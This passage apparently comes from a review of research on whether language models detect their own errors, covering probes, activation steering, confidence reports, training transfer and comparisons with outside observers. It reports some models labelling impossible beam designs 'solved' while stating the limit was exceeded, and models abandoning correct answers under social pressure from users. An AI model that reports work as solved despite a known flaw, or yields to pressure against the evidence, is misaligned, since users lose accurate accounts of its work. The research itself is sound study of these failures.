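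Taking a majority vote over many replies doesn't necessarily make a model better at judging solutions. Wang, Wu and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B judge 200 solutions from BIG-Bench Mistake, half of them correct, 241 times each. The most common reply was right for 51.0% of solutions, while a single reply was right 51.6% of the time on average. Always answering "correct" would have scored 50%. The model gave the same reply all 241 times for 90 of the solutions. Its mistakes were mostly systematic, so a majority vote couldn't remove them.

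### The source of the errors

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the step where an error starts from the step where it first shows. In the apple problem, a reader who checks each step against the ones before it might accept the line stating that 30% of 240 is 72, since the arithmetic is correct, and object only when the model packs those 72 apples into boxes. The paper's method, PRO, checks whether each step fits with the next one as well as with those before it. It then has a model rewrite the most suspicious steps to see whether the inconsistency disappears.

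On 400 grade-school mathematics solutions from *ProcessBench*, PRO located 0 to 6 percentage points more errors than a method that only checks forwards. With DeepSeek-V3.2, PRO located 80.7% of errors, the same as a single reading of the whole solution, but wrongly rejected far fewer correct solutions. PRO's advantage over the forward-only method was larger on long chains of sums with planted errors. It scored 56.5% on the longest chains, compared with 46.6% for the forward-only method, but had no advantage on the shortest.

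The same study found large differences between natural and planted errors when models simply read the whole solution:

| Model | Natural errors located, mathematics | Planted errors located, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.7% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.6% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% | 17.8% |

We can't conclude that planted errors are harder to locate, because the subject changed as well. Planted errors can also be very easy to detect. When Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma judge GPT-4o's wrong answers, d′ was 2.57 for plausible answers and 5.08 for answers from an unrelated subject. A score on planted errors therefore depends heavily on who planted them and how.

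Most localization scores also provide little evidence of self-knowledge, because the model is checking work it did not write. In *FaithSieve*, GPT-4o wrote all the proofs and other models judged them. Models may find their own errors harder to detect. Gemma's d′ was 1.67 for its own answers, lower than even for GPT-4o's plausible wrong answers, perhaps because Gemma's errors were the answers to which it had assigned the highest probability. To measure how well models locate their own errors, a researcher could give each model a mix of its own faulty solutions and those of other models, as Jin and colleagues did for verdicts.

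### Impossible designs marked as solved

A model can also state exactly what is wrong and still not act on it. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. In half of the problems, the stated load or speed was beyond the point where the beam would collapse or the disk would burst, so at least one of the requested quantities did not exist. The models had to label each reply "solved" or "cannot solve". Separate questions tested whether they could calculate the limit. The table shows how seven of the models did on the beam problems.

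| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Possible beams solved | Limits calculated accurately, beams and disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0/20 | 19/20 | 9/10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1/20 | 20/20 | 10/10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2/20 | 20/20 | 10/10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15/20 | 20/20 | 10/10 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20/20 | 20/20 | 10/10 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20/20 | 20/20 | 9/10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20/20 | 20/20 | 10/10 |

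Poor arithmetic can't explain the first three rows. These models accepted some loads that were 10% or 30% above the collapse limit, even though their typical error in calculating that limit was at most 0.014%. The last three models rejected every impossible beam, so the problem is not common to all recent models.

Yang and Wang could analyse 74 replies in which the first three models accepted an impossible beam or disk. Of these, 27, all from the two Claude models, stated the violation or printed a limit below the requested value, then reported "solved". For one beam that would collapse at 1.70 times its reference load, Opus 5 wrote that the requested factor of 2.21 exceeded the limit, but still returned an answer. Another 29 replies were consistent with a changed problem, usually one with a stronger beam, and the other 18 showed no sign of a check. Yang and Wang classified the replies with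 a text rule, and the results mostly matched another language model's classifications, but no person checked them.

In Nelson and Narens's terms, the 27 replies look like failures of control, because the model had worked out the relevant fact and put it in the reply. The 18 replies with no visible check could be failures of either monitoring or control.

Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 impossible designs in a new set when Yang and Wang asked for a full answer. When they asked only whether the load or speed was possible, it rejected all 40 and none of the possible designs. The model could therefore judge the designs correctly when asked, but it may not have noticed the problem while writing the full answers, because the narrower question directs attention to the limit.

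The model may have avoided the "cannot solve" label because three of the four quantities requested for each beam were still valid, and a single label would have withheld those too. Yang and Wang tested this explanation by varying the number of valid quantities. It predicts fewer rejections when more quantities are valid, but Opus 5 rejected 14 of 20 impossible beams with no valid quantities and 18 of 20 with three.

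Clearer instructions increased rejections on some problems. On the original beams, Opus 5's rejections rose from 3 to 10 out of 20 when the prompt included explicit instructions on when to decline, and to 14 when each quantity had its own label. The advantage of separate labels did not carry over consistently to new designs. A low rejection rate is therefore evidence of how a model responds to a particular prompt, not of whether it can recognise the flaw.

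### Flips under pressure

Models also make the opposite mistake, changing an answer without finding anything wrong with it. Earlier research found that asking "Are you sure?" led ten models to abandon correct answers. *Certainty robustness* (2026) lists four outcomes of such a challenge, in which a model keeps a right answer, abandons a right answer, corrects a wrong answer or repeats a wrong answer. Counting only the abandoned right answers favours a model that rarely changes its answers, while counting only the corrected ones favours a model that always changes them when challenged.

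Changing an answer under pressure can be reasonable. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out that a user's doubt suggests the answer may be wrong, because users who agree rarely ask again. Suppose a model's answer has an 80% chance of being right, and users object to 10% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer is right drops to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.12) = 40%. The model now has good reason to doubt its answer, but that reason came from the user, so changing the answer is no evidence that the model knew about an error beforehand.

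In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) applied the same pressure to right and wrong answers. For each of seven models, they chose questions the model had answered the same way four times in a row, up to 150 answered correctly and 150 incorrectly. A simulated user then argued for the right answer if the model had been wrong, and for a wrong one otherwise. The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise, cited a textbook or repeated the demand.

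| Model | Gave in to a wrong user | d′ between right and wrong users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | At most 25% | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Three Ministral models | 53% to 81% | Below 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% to 97% | Below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% to 100% | Too close to the ceiling to estimate |

When the user was right, every model except the two GPT-6 models corrected its answer at least 79% of the time. Llama gave in almost every time, whether the user was right or wrong, so its high correction rate is misleading on its own. When the user just asked it to double-check, Llama changed only 4% of its right answers, so social pressure clearly caused most of its changes.

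The GPT-6 models' higher d′ shows that they distinguished good corrections from bad ones, but not that they knew their first answers were wrong. The user supplied the alternative, so a model could succeed by recognising the right answer once it saw it. The models' right and wrong first answers also came from different questions. A model that accepts corrections more often on hard questions, where it is more often wrong, will get a positive d′ even if it never compares the two answers. Asking a model to double-check its answer avoids the first problem because it offers no alternative. When asked to do this, the models changed 3% to 40% of wrong answers and 0% to 21% of right ones.

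The kind of pressure mattered more than its strength. Citing a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to give in than plain disagreement did, and made four of them worse at distinguishing users who were right from users who were wrong, even though the models could not look up the textbook. Stronger wording generally had little further effect, though it made the GPT-6 models give in less often. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) similarly found that labelling a source as an authority can make models more likely to adopt its answer, whether or not the answer is right. *Who Flips?* (2026) removes any overt objection and varies only the counterargument and its attributed source, to separate the effect of argument from that of pressure.

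Telling a model to resist pressure mostly makes it change its answers less often, whether the user is right or wrong. Basta and colleagues instructed three models to change an answer only if the change held up under a fresh check. When users claimed expertise, the instruction reduced how often Llama gave in to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced how often Llama accepted valid corrections from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna also gave in less often to both right and wrong users, but did not get better at telling them apart.

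Giving in on answers didn't predict giving in on actions. In a second experiment, the models acted as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Despite similar pressure, Llama never made the change in 960 conversations without valid verification. The agents had a clear rule and a system message to check it against, whereas the users in the first experiment offered nothing the model could verify.

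## Evidence from interventions and training

A probe can predict a model's behaviour even if the model never uses the signal the probe reads. An intervention tests whether the model uses it. The researcher changes the signal inside the model, keeps the question the same, and checks whether the model's answers or reports change. The experiments that patched hidden states after an answer did this, as did the failed attempts to steer looped models. Training is also an intervention. If several measures reflect one construct, training a model on one of them should improve the others.

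### What the controls rule out

Activation steering adds a vector to the hidden state while the model runs:

new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × direction

The direction in which researchers shift a model's hidden states may come from a probe's weights or from the difference between two average hidden states. A large enough shift in any direction can change the model's output, so researchers repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length. If those have no effect, the size of the shift can't explain the result.

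Two steering vectors of equal length may not disturb a model equally. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, notes that a random direction is usually almost at right angles to the directions a model uses, so it tends to do less damage. A stricter control scales up the random vector until it changes the next-token probabilities as much as the vector being tested does.

In a sham run, the researcher asks the model the same questions without first changing anything. Sham runs are needed because a model that always reports a change would otherwise appear to detect every one. When they are included, its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level.

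### Planted errors and the model's own errors

Goel and colleagues built 1,400 arithmetic chains from 500 problems. Of these, 500 were clean and 900 had an error planted in one step, such as a value that was too high by 1 or ten times too large. All later steps followed from the wrong value. Their probes detected the planted errors almost perfectly but were near chance at predicting which ones would spoil the final answer:

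| Model | AUROC, detecting a planted error | AUROC, predicting a spoiled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.993 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning | 0.989 | 0.50 |

The probes may have detected unusual numbers instead of faulty arithmetic. The clean and corrupted versions of a problem contain different values, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that surface features such as digits, units and size correlate with the label. When they averaged the hidden states over the whole text, a probe reached about 0.91 at layer 0. The model has not done any computation at that point, so the hidden states reflect only which tokens the text contains.

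The probes may have detected something more general, because probes trained on four kinds of error detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91 in every model, even when the fifth was a value too high by 1. However, the problems came from templates with fixed lists of numbers, so correct values may have been rounder than values one higher. A better test would use each number once as the right value and once as the wrong value, in different problems, so that a probe that only recognised unusual-looking numbers would have an AUROC of 0.5.

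Even a probe that passed this test would be detecting errors the experimenters planted, not the model's own. The second AUROC doesn't isolate the model's own errors either, because an answer counted as spoiled only if the model was right without the planted error. The models solved 13% to 31% of the clean problems, so most of the answers that didn't count as spoiled were also wrong. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-4B got 1.2% of the corrupted problems right, so its AUROC of 0.50 comes from comparing wrong answers almost entirely with other wrong answers.

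The two AUROCs have different targets, so the gap between them is not a failure of convergent validity. If all planted errors show up about equally strongly in the hidden states, the probe's score will barely vary among corrupted chains and can't predict which errors spoil the answer. A probe trained directly to predict spoiled answers might do better.

The near-chance scores are also imprecise. Each model produced 258 replies across three conditions, which implies 86 problems. At most about 27 of those could count as spoiled, so if the second AUROC uses the same problems, the 95% interval around a score of 0.50 is at least as wide as 0.37 to 0.63.

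Goel and colleagues then used the probe to trigger three kinds of repair. These are the totals for Qwen2.5-3B on 65 chains:

| Repair | What happens when the probe signals an error | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | The prompt gains an instruction to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Replace prior | The model rewrites the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Branch and pick | The model writes four continuations, and the one with the lowest error score from the probe is kept | 4 | 1 |

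On Llama-3.1-8B, branch and pick corrected four wrong answers and didn't make any correct answers wrong. All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. There was also no comparison with a random choice among the four continuations, so we can't attribute the gain to the probe.

After the previous step was replaced, the probe signalled an error in 32% to 39% of chains, down from at least 96%, but accuracy improved little. This is weak evidence that the signal does not affect the models' answers, because these models usually fail even without a planted error. The repairs also changed the text rather than the hidden-state direction that the probe reads. Goel and colleagues therefore claim only that the error is decodable, not that the signal affects the answer.

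### Steering that changes accuracy

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, intervened on the models' hidden states. They first gave 11 models, with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, right and wrong answers to questions from TruthfulQA. Probes separated the right answers from the wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97. Question difficulty can't explain this separation, since each question came with both kinds of answer. But the researchers supplied the answers, so these probes did not detect the models' own mistakes.

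In four of the models, output-based measures such as P(True) and disagreement among sampled answers scored only 0.44 to 0.64. An earlier version of *The Confidence Manifold* concluded that the models have a correctness signal that their outputs do not express. The current version claims an advantage for probes only on questions about misconceptions. On three other datasets, P(True) for Qwen2-7B reached 0.93 to 0.95, about as good as a classifier on its hidden states. Two of the four models were versions of GPT-2, which predates instruction tuning, so their poor P(True) scores are unsurprising.

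Cho and colleagues then added the probe's direction to the hidden states while models answered 617 new TruthfulQA questions. Qwen2-7B's error rate was 56% without steering. The strongest push towards wrong answers raised it to 61%, and the strongest push towards right answers lowered it to 52%. This total shift of 9.1 percentage points replaces the 10.9 in the earlier version. Random directions changed the error rate by 0.8 points, and directions at right angles to the probe's changed it by 0.3. Across six models, the probe's direction shifted the error rate by 2.8 to 10.0 points.

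The random directions matched the real direction only in length, so they may have disturbed the models less than it did. But general disturbance is unlikely to make answers more accurate, so the experiment is still good evidence that the real direction affects which answers the models give.

Steering a model along a direction can improve its accuracy even if the model doesn't use that direction to judge its answers, so the improvement is not evidence that it does. For example, steering might make the model count the good apples instead of the bad ones in the apple problem. It would then answer $126 instead of $54, and its error rate would fall, without the model evaluating any answer. The direction might also represent how closely a statement resembles a popular myth. Steering the model away from myths would then improve its score on TruthfulQA even if it never checked its answers.

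To test for self-judgement, a researcher would have to keep the answer fixed. The model would write $54, and the researcher would start steering only when asking whether that was correct. If steering changed the model's verdict on $54 but not its replies to unrelated yes-or-no questions, the steered direction would probably play some part in self-judgement.

Cho and colleagues also removed the direction from the hidden states, which reduced probe performance to chance in all five models they tested. They conclude that the direction is necessary for detection, but the detection here is done by the researchers' probes. Removing the information that a linear probe uses will stop the probe from working whether or not the model uses that information.

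### Steering that changes willingness to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) make the best case that models act on their confidence. They gave models multiple-choice questions with four answers and an option to abstain. For Gemma 3 27B, they built a steering direction by subtracting the average hidden state for 25 low-confidence answers from the average for 25 high-confidence ones. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

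Switching from the strongest steering towards low confidence to the strongest steering towards high confidence cut Gemma's abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. This steering mostly changed how often Gemma answered, unlike the steering in *The Confidence Manifold*, which changed how often models were right.

However, the direction may represent a preference for answering rather than confidence in being right. Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction was already likely to affect abstention. Taking the direction from questions with no option to abstain would be a fairer test.

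Their mediation analysis has a similar problem, because the supposed cause is nearly the same quantity as the outcome. The analysis attributes 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained whenever abstaining was more probable than any real answer.

The small change in accuracy also suggests that Gemma's decisions to abstain contained little information about its errors. The published figures imply that Gemma was right on about 51% of the extra questions that steering made it answer, compared with 59% of the questions it answered even when steered towards low confidence.

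Evidence from GPT-4o avoids the problem with the steering direction because the researchers used token probabilities to measure the model's confidence before introducing the option to abstain. This confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty did. Stated confidence also independently predicted abstention in all four models they analysed, although it was worse than token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. What models report therefore converges somewhat with what they do, but a tendency towards caution that affects both could partly explain this.

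GPT-4o's confidence affected which questions it answered, but the model didn't use most of the information its confidence gave about its errors. When it could abstain, it answered 43.4% of the questions with 69.1% accuracy, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer all of them. Its token-based confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. If that confidence were normally distributed among both right and wrong answers, answering only the 43.4% of questions with the highest confidence would have given an accuracy of about 94%.

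### Whether answers and predicted confidence share components

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the parts of a model that produce an answer also produce the information a probe uses to predict success. They studied eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe to predict the share that were right from the model's hidden state at the end of the question.

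They then used causal tracing, erasing the subject of a question, such as a person's name, from the model's input and restoring one hidden state at a time from the original run. If the answer and the probe's prediction depend on the same components, each restoration should recover the same proportion of both. Suppose erasing the name lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.2 and the probe's prediction from 0.9 to 0.3. If restoring one hidden state brings the prediction halfway back, to 0.6, it should also bring the probability of the right answer halfway back, to 0.5.

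This rule explained more than 60% of the variation in the probability of the right answer in most cases. Teplica and colleagues also switched off individual layer components in 38 combinations of model and dataset. In 36 of them, the effects on accuracy matched those on the probe's predictions better than chance, although the match was looser (median R² of 0.33).

These results fit the first-order view of confidence and are evidence against a wholly separate system for predicting success on factual questions. They don't contradict the evidence of a separate evaluation after the answer, because this probe reads the hidden state before the model answers.

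But nearly any probe that depends on the subject of the question might behave the same way. Without the person's name, a model can't retrieve the fact, and a probe can't detect how familiar the model is with the person. Running the same test with a probe for the question's topic would test discriminant validity by showing whether the overlap is specific to confidence.

The causal tracing also provides little evidence about errors. Teplica and colleagues excluded questions on which the model gave the right answer a probability of 5% or less, which removed cases where it was confidently wrong. They traced the confidence predicted by the probe, not confidence stated by the model. This predicted confidence could also rise while the probability of the right answer fell, as it did when they restored the word "Google" in a question about who owns Google Street View.

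### Asking models whether something changed

Ferrara tested whether eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters can report a change to their own computation. Ferrara altered the models' hidden states at layer 16, asked them whether anything had changed, and compared their replies with those from sham runs.

No model distinguished real changes from shams. Over 11,216 pairs of real and sham trials with Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the AUROC was 0.5007, and Ferrara calculates that any advantage over chance is smaller than 0.0015. A separate comparison of all eight models had 508 usable pairs, too few to rule out modest abilities in individual models.

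Linear probes on the hidden states distinguished real changes from shams with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, and made no errors on 48 test cases when they read later layers. After brief training to report such changes, a version of Qwen correctly identified all 100 real changes and all 100 shams in a new test. The untrained model therefore did not fail because its hidden states lacked the information or because the test was insensitive.

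Qwen's stated confidence also partly distinguished real changes from shams, with an AUROC of 0.647. Its confidence was lower after a real change, although its yes-or-no reply never varied. However, the change may have lowered confidence by disrupting the computation, without the model detecting anything.

These results support a distinction between decodable and reportable information, but they are weak evidence about whether models know when they are wrong. People can recognise a mistake without being able to say whether an experimenter has stimulated their brain. A language model might likewise recognise that $54 is the wrong answer without noticing an artificial change to layer 16.

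### Training as a test of convergence

If training a model on one measure also improves very different measures, they may all reflect the same construct. But they could also improve together because the model got better at the task or became more likely to answer "no". A lack of transfer is ambiguous too, because training may only teach the model to turn an internal signal into a particular kind of reply. The most informative result would be an improvement in an untrained measure with no change in accuracy or the overall rate of "yes" replies.

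Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested two closely related measures on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. The models either stated their confidence in one answer or chose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. To train the models, Steyvers and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and used the agreement among those answers to estimate the chance of being right.

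Training on stated confidence substantially improved that measure. On school maths problems, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and its calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Accuracy across the test sets barely changed, so better answers don't explain the gain. Training on either measure alone did not reliably improve the other, but training on both together improved both.

This is evidence against a single skill that improves for every kind of reply when a model is trained on one. It doesn't rule out a shared internal signal, since the models may have learned only how to express that signal as a number or a choice. The AUROC gain may reflect only that the models learned which questions are hard, because the training target, agreement among sampled answers, is a property of the question. Training on agreement would also teach a model to be confident in a wrong answer that it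 gives every time.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, found more transfer. They asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. Their training method made many slightly altered copies of a model and moved its weights towards the copies that scored best:

| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
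|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 points | 1 point |
| Wrong answer | 0 points | 1 point |

After training, Qwen2.5-3B's "yes" and "no" replies were much better at distinguishing questions it got right from those it got wrong, with d′ rising from 0.29 to 1.02. The model also improved on a prompt not used in training, which allowed it to answer "I don't know". On that prompt, its choice of whether to answer matched its correctness in 78.1% of cases, up from 59.9%.

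However, the training also rewarded right answers, and the model's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 51.2%. Qwen2.5-1.5B gives clearer evidence because its d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell slightly, from 42.9% to 41.9%. Its choices on the "I don't know" prompt also improved, from 52.3% to 64.6%. This suggests that the two kinds of reply share something that training can improve. That could be a sense of which questions are hard, since the models judged whether they knew an answer without seeing the answer they had given.

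To rule out simple reliance on familiar subjects, Park and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-1.5B facts from invented stories. Training on ordinary trivia then raised the model's d′ on questions about the stories from 0.20 to 0.65, but the share of its replies that matched whether it was correct fell from 53.9% to 49.0%. The model got 51.1% of the questions right, so always saying "no" would have matched 48.9% of the time. With a d′ of 0.65, a 49.0% match is possible only if the model said "no" to nearly every question, including those on facts it had just learned. The higher d′ therefore depends on very few "yes" replies, and the model may still have been rejecting unfamiliar subjects.

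Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen2.5 models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge whether their own solutions were correct. The models trained only to judge solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 38.4% after training on judging and 38.9% after training on solving. The version trained on judging used about a quarter as many tokens.

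Chen and colleagues also had the models judge solutions that another model had written:

| Model | Accuracy before training | After training on solving | After training on judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

They conclude that learning to judge improves solving but not the reverse. The table shows an exception: for the 7-billion-parameter model, both kinds of training improved judgement by similar amounts. Training the smallest model on solving improved its solving only slightly, so there was little gain to carry over to judgement. Its accuracy on one standard set of problems, with each answer decided by majority vote, rose only from 52.2% to 54.2%.

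The transfer from judging to solving may also have little to do with self-knowledge. A model can judge a mathematical solution by working through the problem again, so practice at judging is partly practice at solving. The models also became better at continuing partly written solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted mistakes. This error correction is useful, but the mistakes were again planted, and a model that is better at mathematics could overcome them without any special knowledge of its own errors.

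## Evidence from comparing a model with other observers

A model may report its errors accurately even when an outside observer could predict them equally well. To test this, researchers give an observer the same task. The observer can be a second language model, a probe on a second model's hidden states, or a classifier that only reads text. If the observer predicts the model's errors as well as the model does, the model's success is no evidence of privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with the example of hunger, which you can recognise in yourself without watching your own behaviour but other people have to infer.

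A model may have private information about its errors even if an observer predicts them better. Suppose a student and a teacher both predict which of the student's exam answers are wrong. The teacher knows the subject better and will probably predict more accurately overall, but only the student remembers which answers were guesses. To detect that knowledge, a researcher would have to check whether combining both sets of predictions is more accurate than using the teacher's alone. Most studies only compare the two predictors, so they can miss private information that the weaker one has.

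### Reading one model's errors from another model's states

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on multiple-choice exam questions. When the models could see the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models, probably because it knew more of the right answers. When they saw only the questions, neither had an advantage in predicting itself. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for Qwen. But Llama gets about 78.3% of these questions right, so always predicting success would have done as well, and we can't tell from these accuracies whether either model knew anything about Llama's errors.

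In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful comparison with Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, in sizes of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes on hidden states at the last token of a question to predict whether a target model would answer it correctly. One probe used the target's own hidden states. Others used a different model's states for the same question, but were still trained on whether the target answered correctly.

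On the full test sets, the target model's own states did not consistently predict its errors better than other models' states did. On factual questions, the probe on Gemma's own states predicted Gemma's errors slightly better than the other probes did. But Gemma's states were also usually the best for predicting the other models' errors, so they may simply represent questions better.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was hiding private information. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A probe that detects what Gemma doesn't know will therefore also predict much of what Llama doesn't know. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports that when one model did not know a fact, a model from another family also did not know it in 76% to 99% of cases, although most of the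 facts were unknown to every model. The facts that models did know overlapped much less.

The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the target's own probe now had a significant lead in all nine combinations of model and dataset. In a second version, they added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as an observer. The three smaller models led by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC when averaged over layers, and by 0.030 to 0.081 at the best layer. The layer-averaged lead was significant in seven of the nine combinations.

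There was no advantage on mathematics. On one of the two datasets, the outside probes scored 0.09 to 0.145 higher at the best layer, although each pair of models disagreed on only about 140 to 220 of that dataset's problems.

Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%, meaning 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC, not five percentage points. The published figures imply that the models' own probes averaged only about 0.50 to 0.57 across layers on these questions, so although the advantage is real, the probes barely predicted which answers would be wrong.

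Testing only on questions that exactly one of the two models gets right also handicaps the outside probe, because any sign that the outside model will succeed is then a sign that the target will fail. Suppose each model gets half of all the questions right, and they are both right or both wrong on 80% of them. If the outside probe perfectly detects whether its own model will succeed, and detects nothing else, its AUROC for the target's correctness is 0.80 on all the questions and 0 on the 20% that only one model gets right.

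The outside probes lost more accuracy than the models' own probes did, but the selection alone would produce that pattern. The pattern therefore doesn't rule out harder questions as an explanation for the gap, contrary to what Ashuach and colleagues argue.

The gap is still evidence that hidden states contain something specific to each model, since a probe that read only features common to all models would not have this disadvantage. But the gap is a poor estimate of how much a model's own states add. A more direct test would use all the questions and check whether adding the target's states to an outside model's states helps more than adding a third model's states.

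The private information may be mostly familiarity with a subject. The advantage appeared only from about layers 10 to 15 onwards, which is consistent with the model retrieving facts from memory. When the target model received only the names and nouns from a question, probes on its states kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets.

Like other probes that use only the question, these can predict errors but can't detect them once the model has answered. The result therefore doesn't rule out that a model has private information about its errors after it has finished. This limitation matters most for mathematics, where the models wrote solutions of up to 2,048 tokens.

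### Whether confidence is specific to the model

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting tested stated confidence instead of hidden states. They asked 20 models to say, yes or no, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks covering facts, general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific code.

An ordinary correlation between two models' replies can be misleading. Suppose a bold model says yes to 900 of 1,000 questions and a cautious one says yes to 300, all of them among the 900. The two may rank the questions identically and differ only in their cut-offs, but their replies correlate at just 0.22. Tetrachoric factor analysis avoids this problem in three steps:

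1. Assume that each model has an unseen, normally distributed estimate of its chances on each question, and says yes when the estimate passes the model's own cut-off.
2. For each pair of models, find the correlation between the unseen estimates that would produce the observed mix of replies. In the example, it is 1.
3. Find the single factor that accounts for as much as possible of these correlations across all the models, then the next, and so on.

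This resembles the latent factor model for an MTMM matrix, with language models in place of measures. If one factor dominates, the language models share a scale of difficulty and differ mainly in how readily they answer yes. On SQuAD, a set of factual questions, one factor explained about 55% of the variation in confidence. Other factors mattered more in general knowledge and law. The estimates for mathematics and code violated the assumption of a normal distribution, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

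Even with a shared scale, the remaining variation could reflect private knowledge. Moran and Whiting looked for such knowledge with pairwise calibration, which tests whether the more confident of two models also does better on a question. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on a set of Olympiad mathematics problems and 0.072 on MathBench, an easier mathematics set.

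Even these small values of τ could arise without private knowledge. Suppose one model says no to every question and gets every question wrong. The comparison then depends only on whether the other model can tell easy questions from hard ones. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, τ fell to about zero on every benchmark except MathBench.

The exception was pairs that matched a reasoning model, trained to work through problems before replying, with a model without that training. The median τ was 0.129 in these pairs, while pairs of models of the same type showed no significant relationship. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it and then reported how the attempt had gone.

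The test is confounded when it compares a model that has tried the problem with one that hasn't. Trying a problem is a sensible way to find out whether you can solve it, but an outsider could make the same attempt or read the model's working. So the resulting confidence is no evidence that the model could sense its limits before trying the problem.

Moran and Whiting also asked whether the shared sense of difficulty was accurate. On SQuAD, the questions' scores on the main confidence factor correlated at 0.591 with their scores on the main performance factor. When they kept only questions where between 10% and 90% of models were right and between 10% and 90% were confident, the correlation fell to 0.230. On the Olympiad problems, it fell from 0.431 to 0.075.

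The correlation moved closer to zero in all eleven tests, but in one it only fell from 0.360 to 0.344. In that test, models that had solved a MathBench problem with extra information judged whether they would have solved it without it.

Models seem to recognise very easy and very hard questions much better than those in between. Some of the drop in correlation could come from restriction of range. If removing the questions the models agreed on cut the spread of confidence scores to a third, that alone would lower the correlation from 0.591 to about 0.24. The drop also reflects a factor that all the models share, so pairwise calibration is better evidence of what each model knows about itself.

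Other models' confidence also predicted a model's errors better than its own confidence did in six of seven cases. Moran and Whiting asked one or two models per benchmark the confidence question 20 times each, and compared each model's share of yes replies with the average reply across all models. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the group average had an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.622 for the model's own replies. But averaging many models cancels individual biases, which asking one model 20 times can't do, so a single other model would be a fairer comparison.

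These findings are compatible with the small factual advantage in hidden states. Hidden states may contain private information that the model's reports leave out, and a yes-or-no reply can't show finer differences in confidence.

### Reports that an outsider can reproduce

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments that seemed to show models reporting their internal states. In one design, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's hidden states, show the model some labelled examples, and have it label new sentences. The sentences describe good and bad behaviour, so the model may be able to infer the labels from their meaning. Classifiers given only the input to the first layer, before the model had processed the sentence, matched or beat the model.

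Singh and colleagues also defined the groups with a probe trained on random labels, so that the groups had no link to meaning. The models then did little better than they would have by always naming the more common group.

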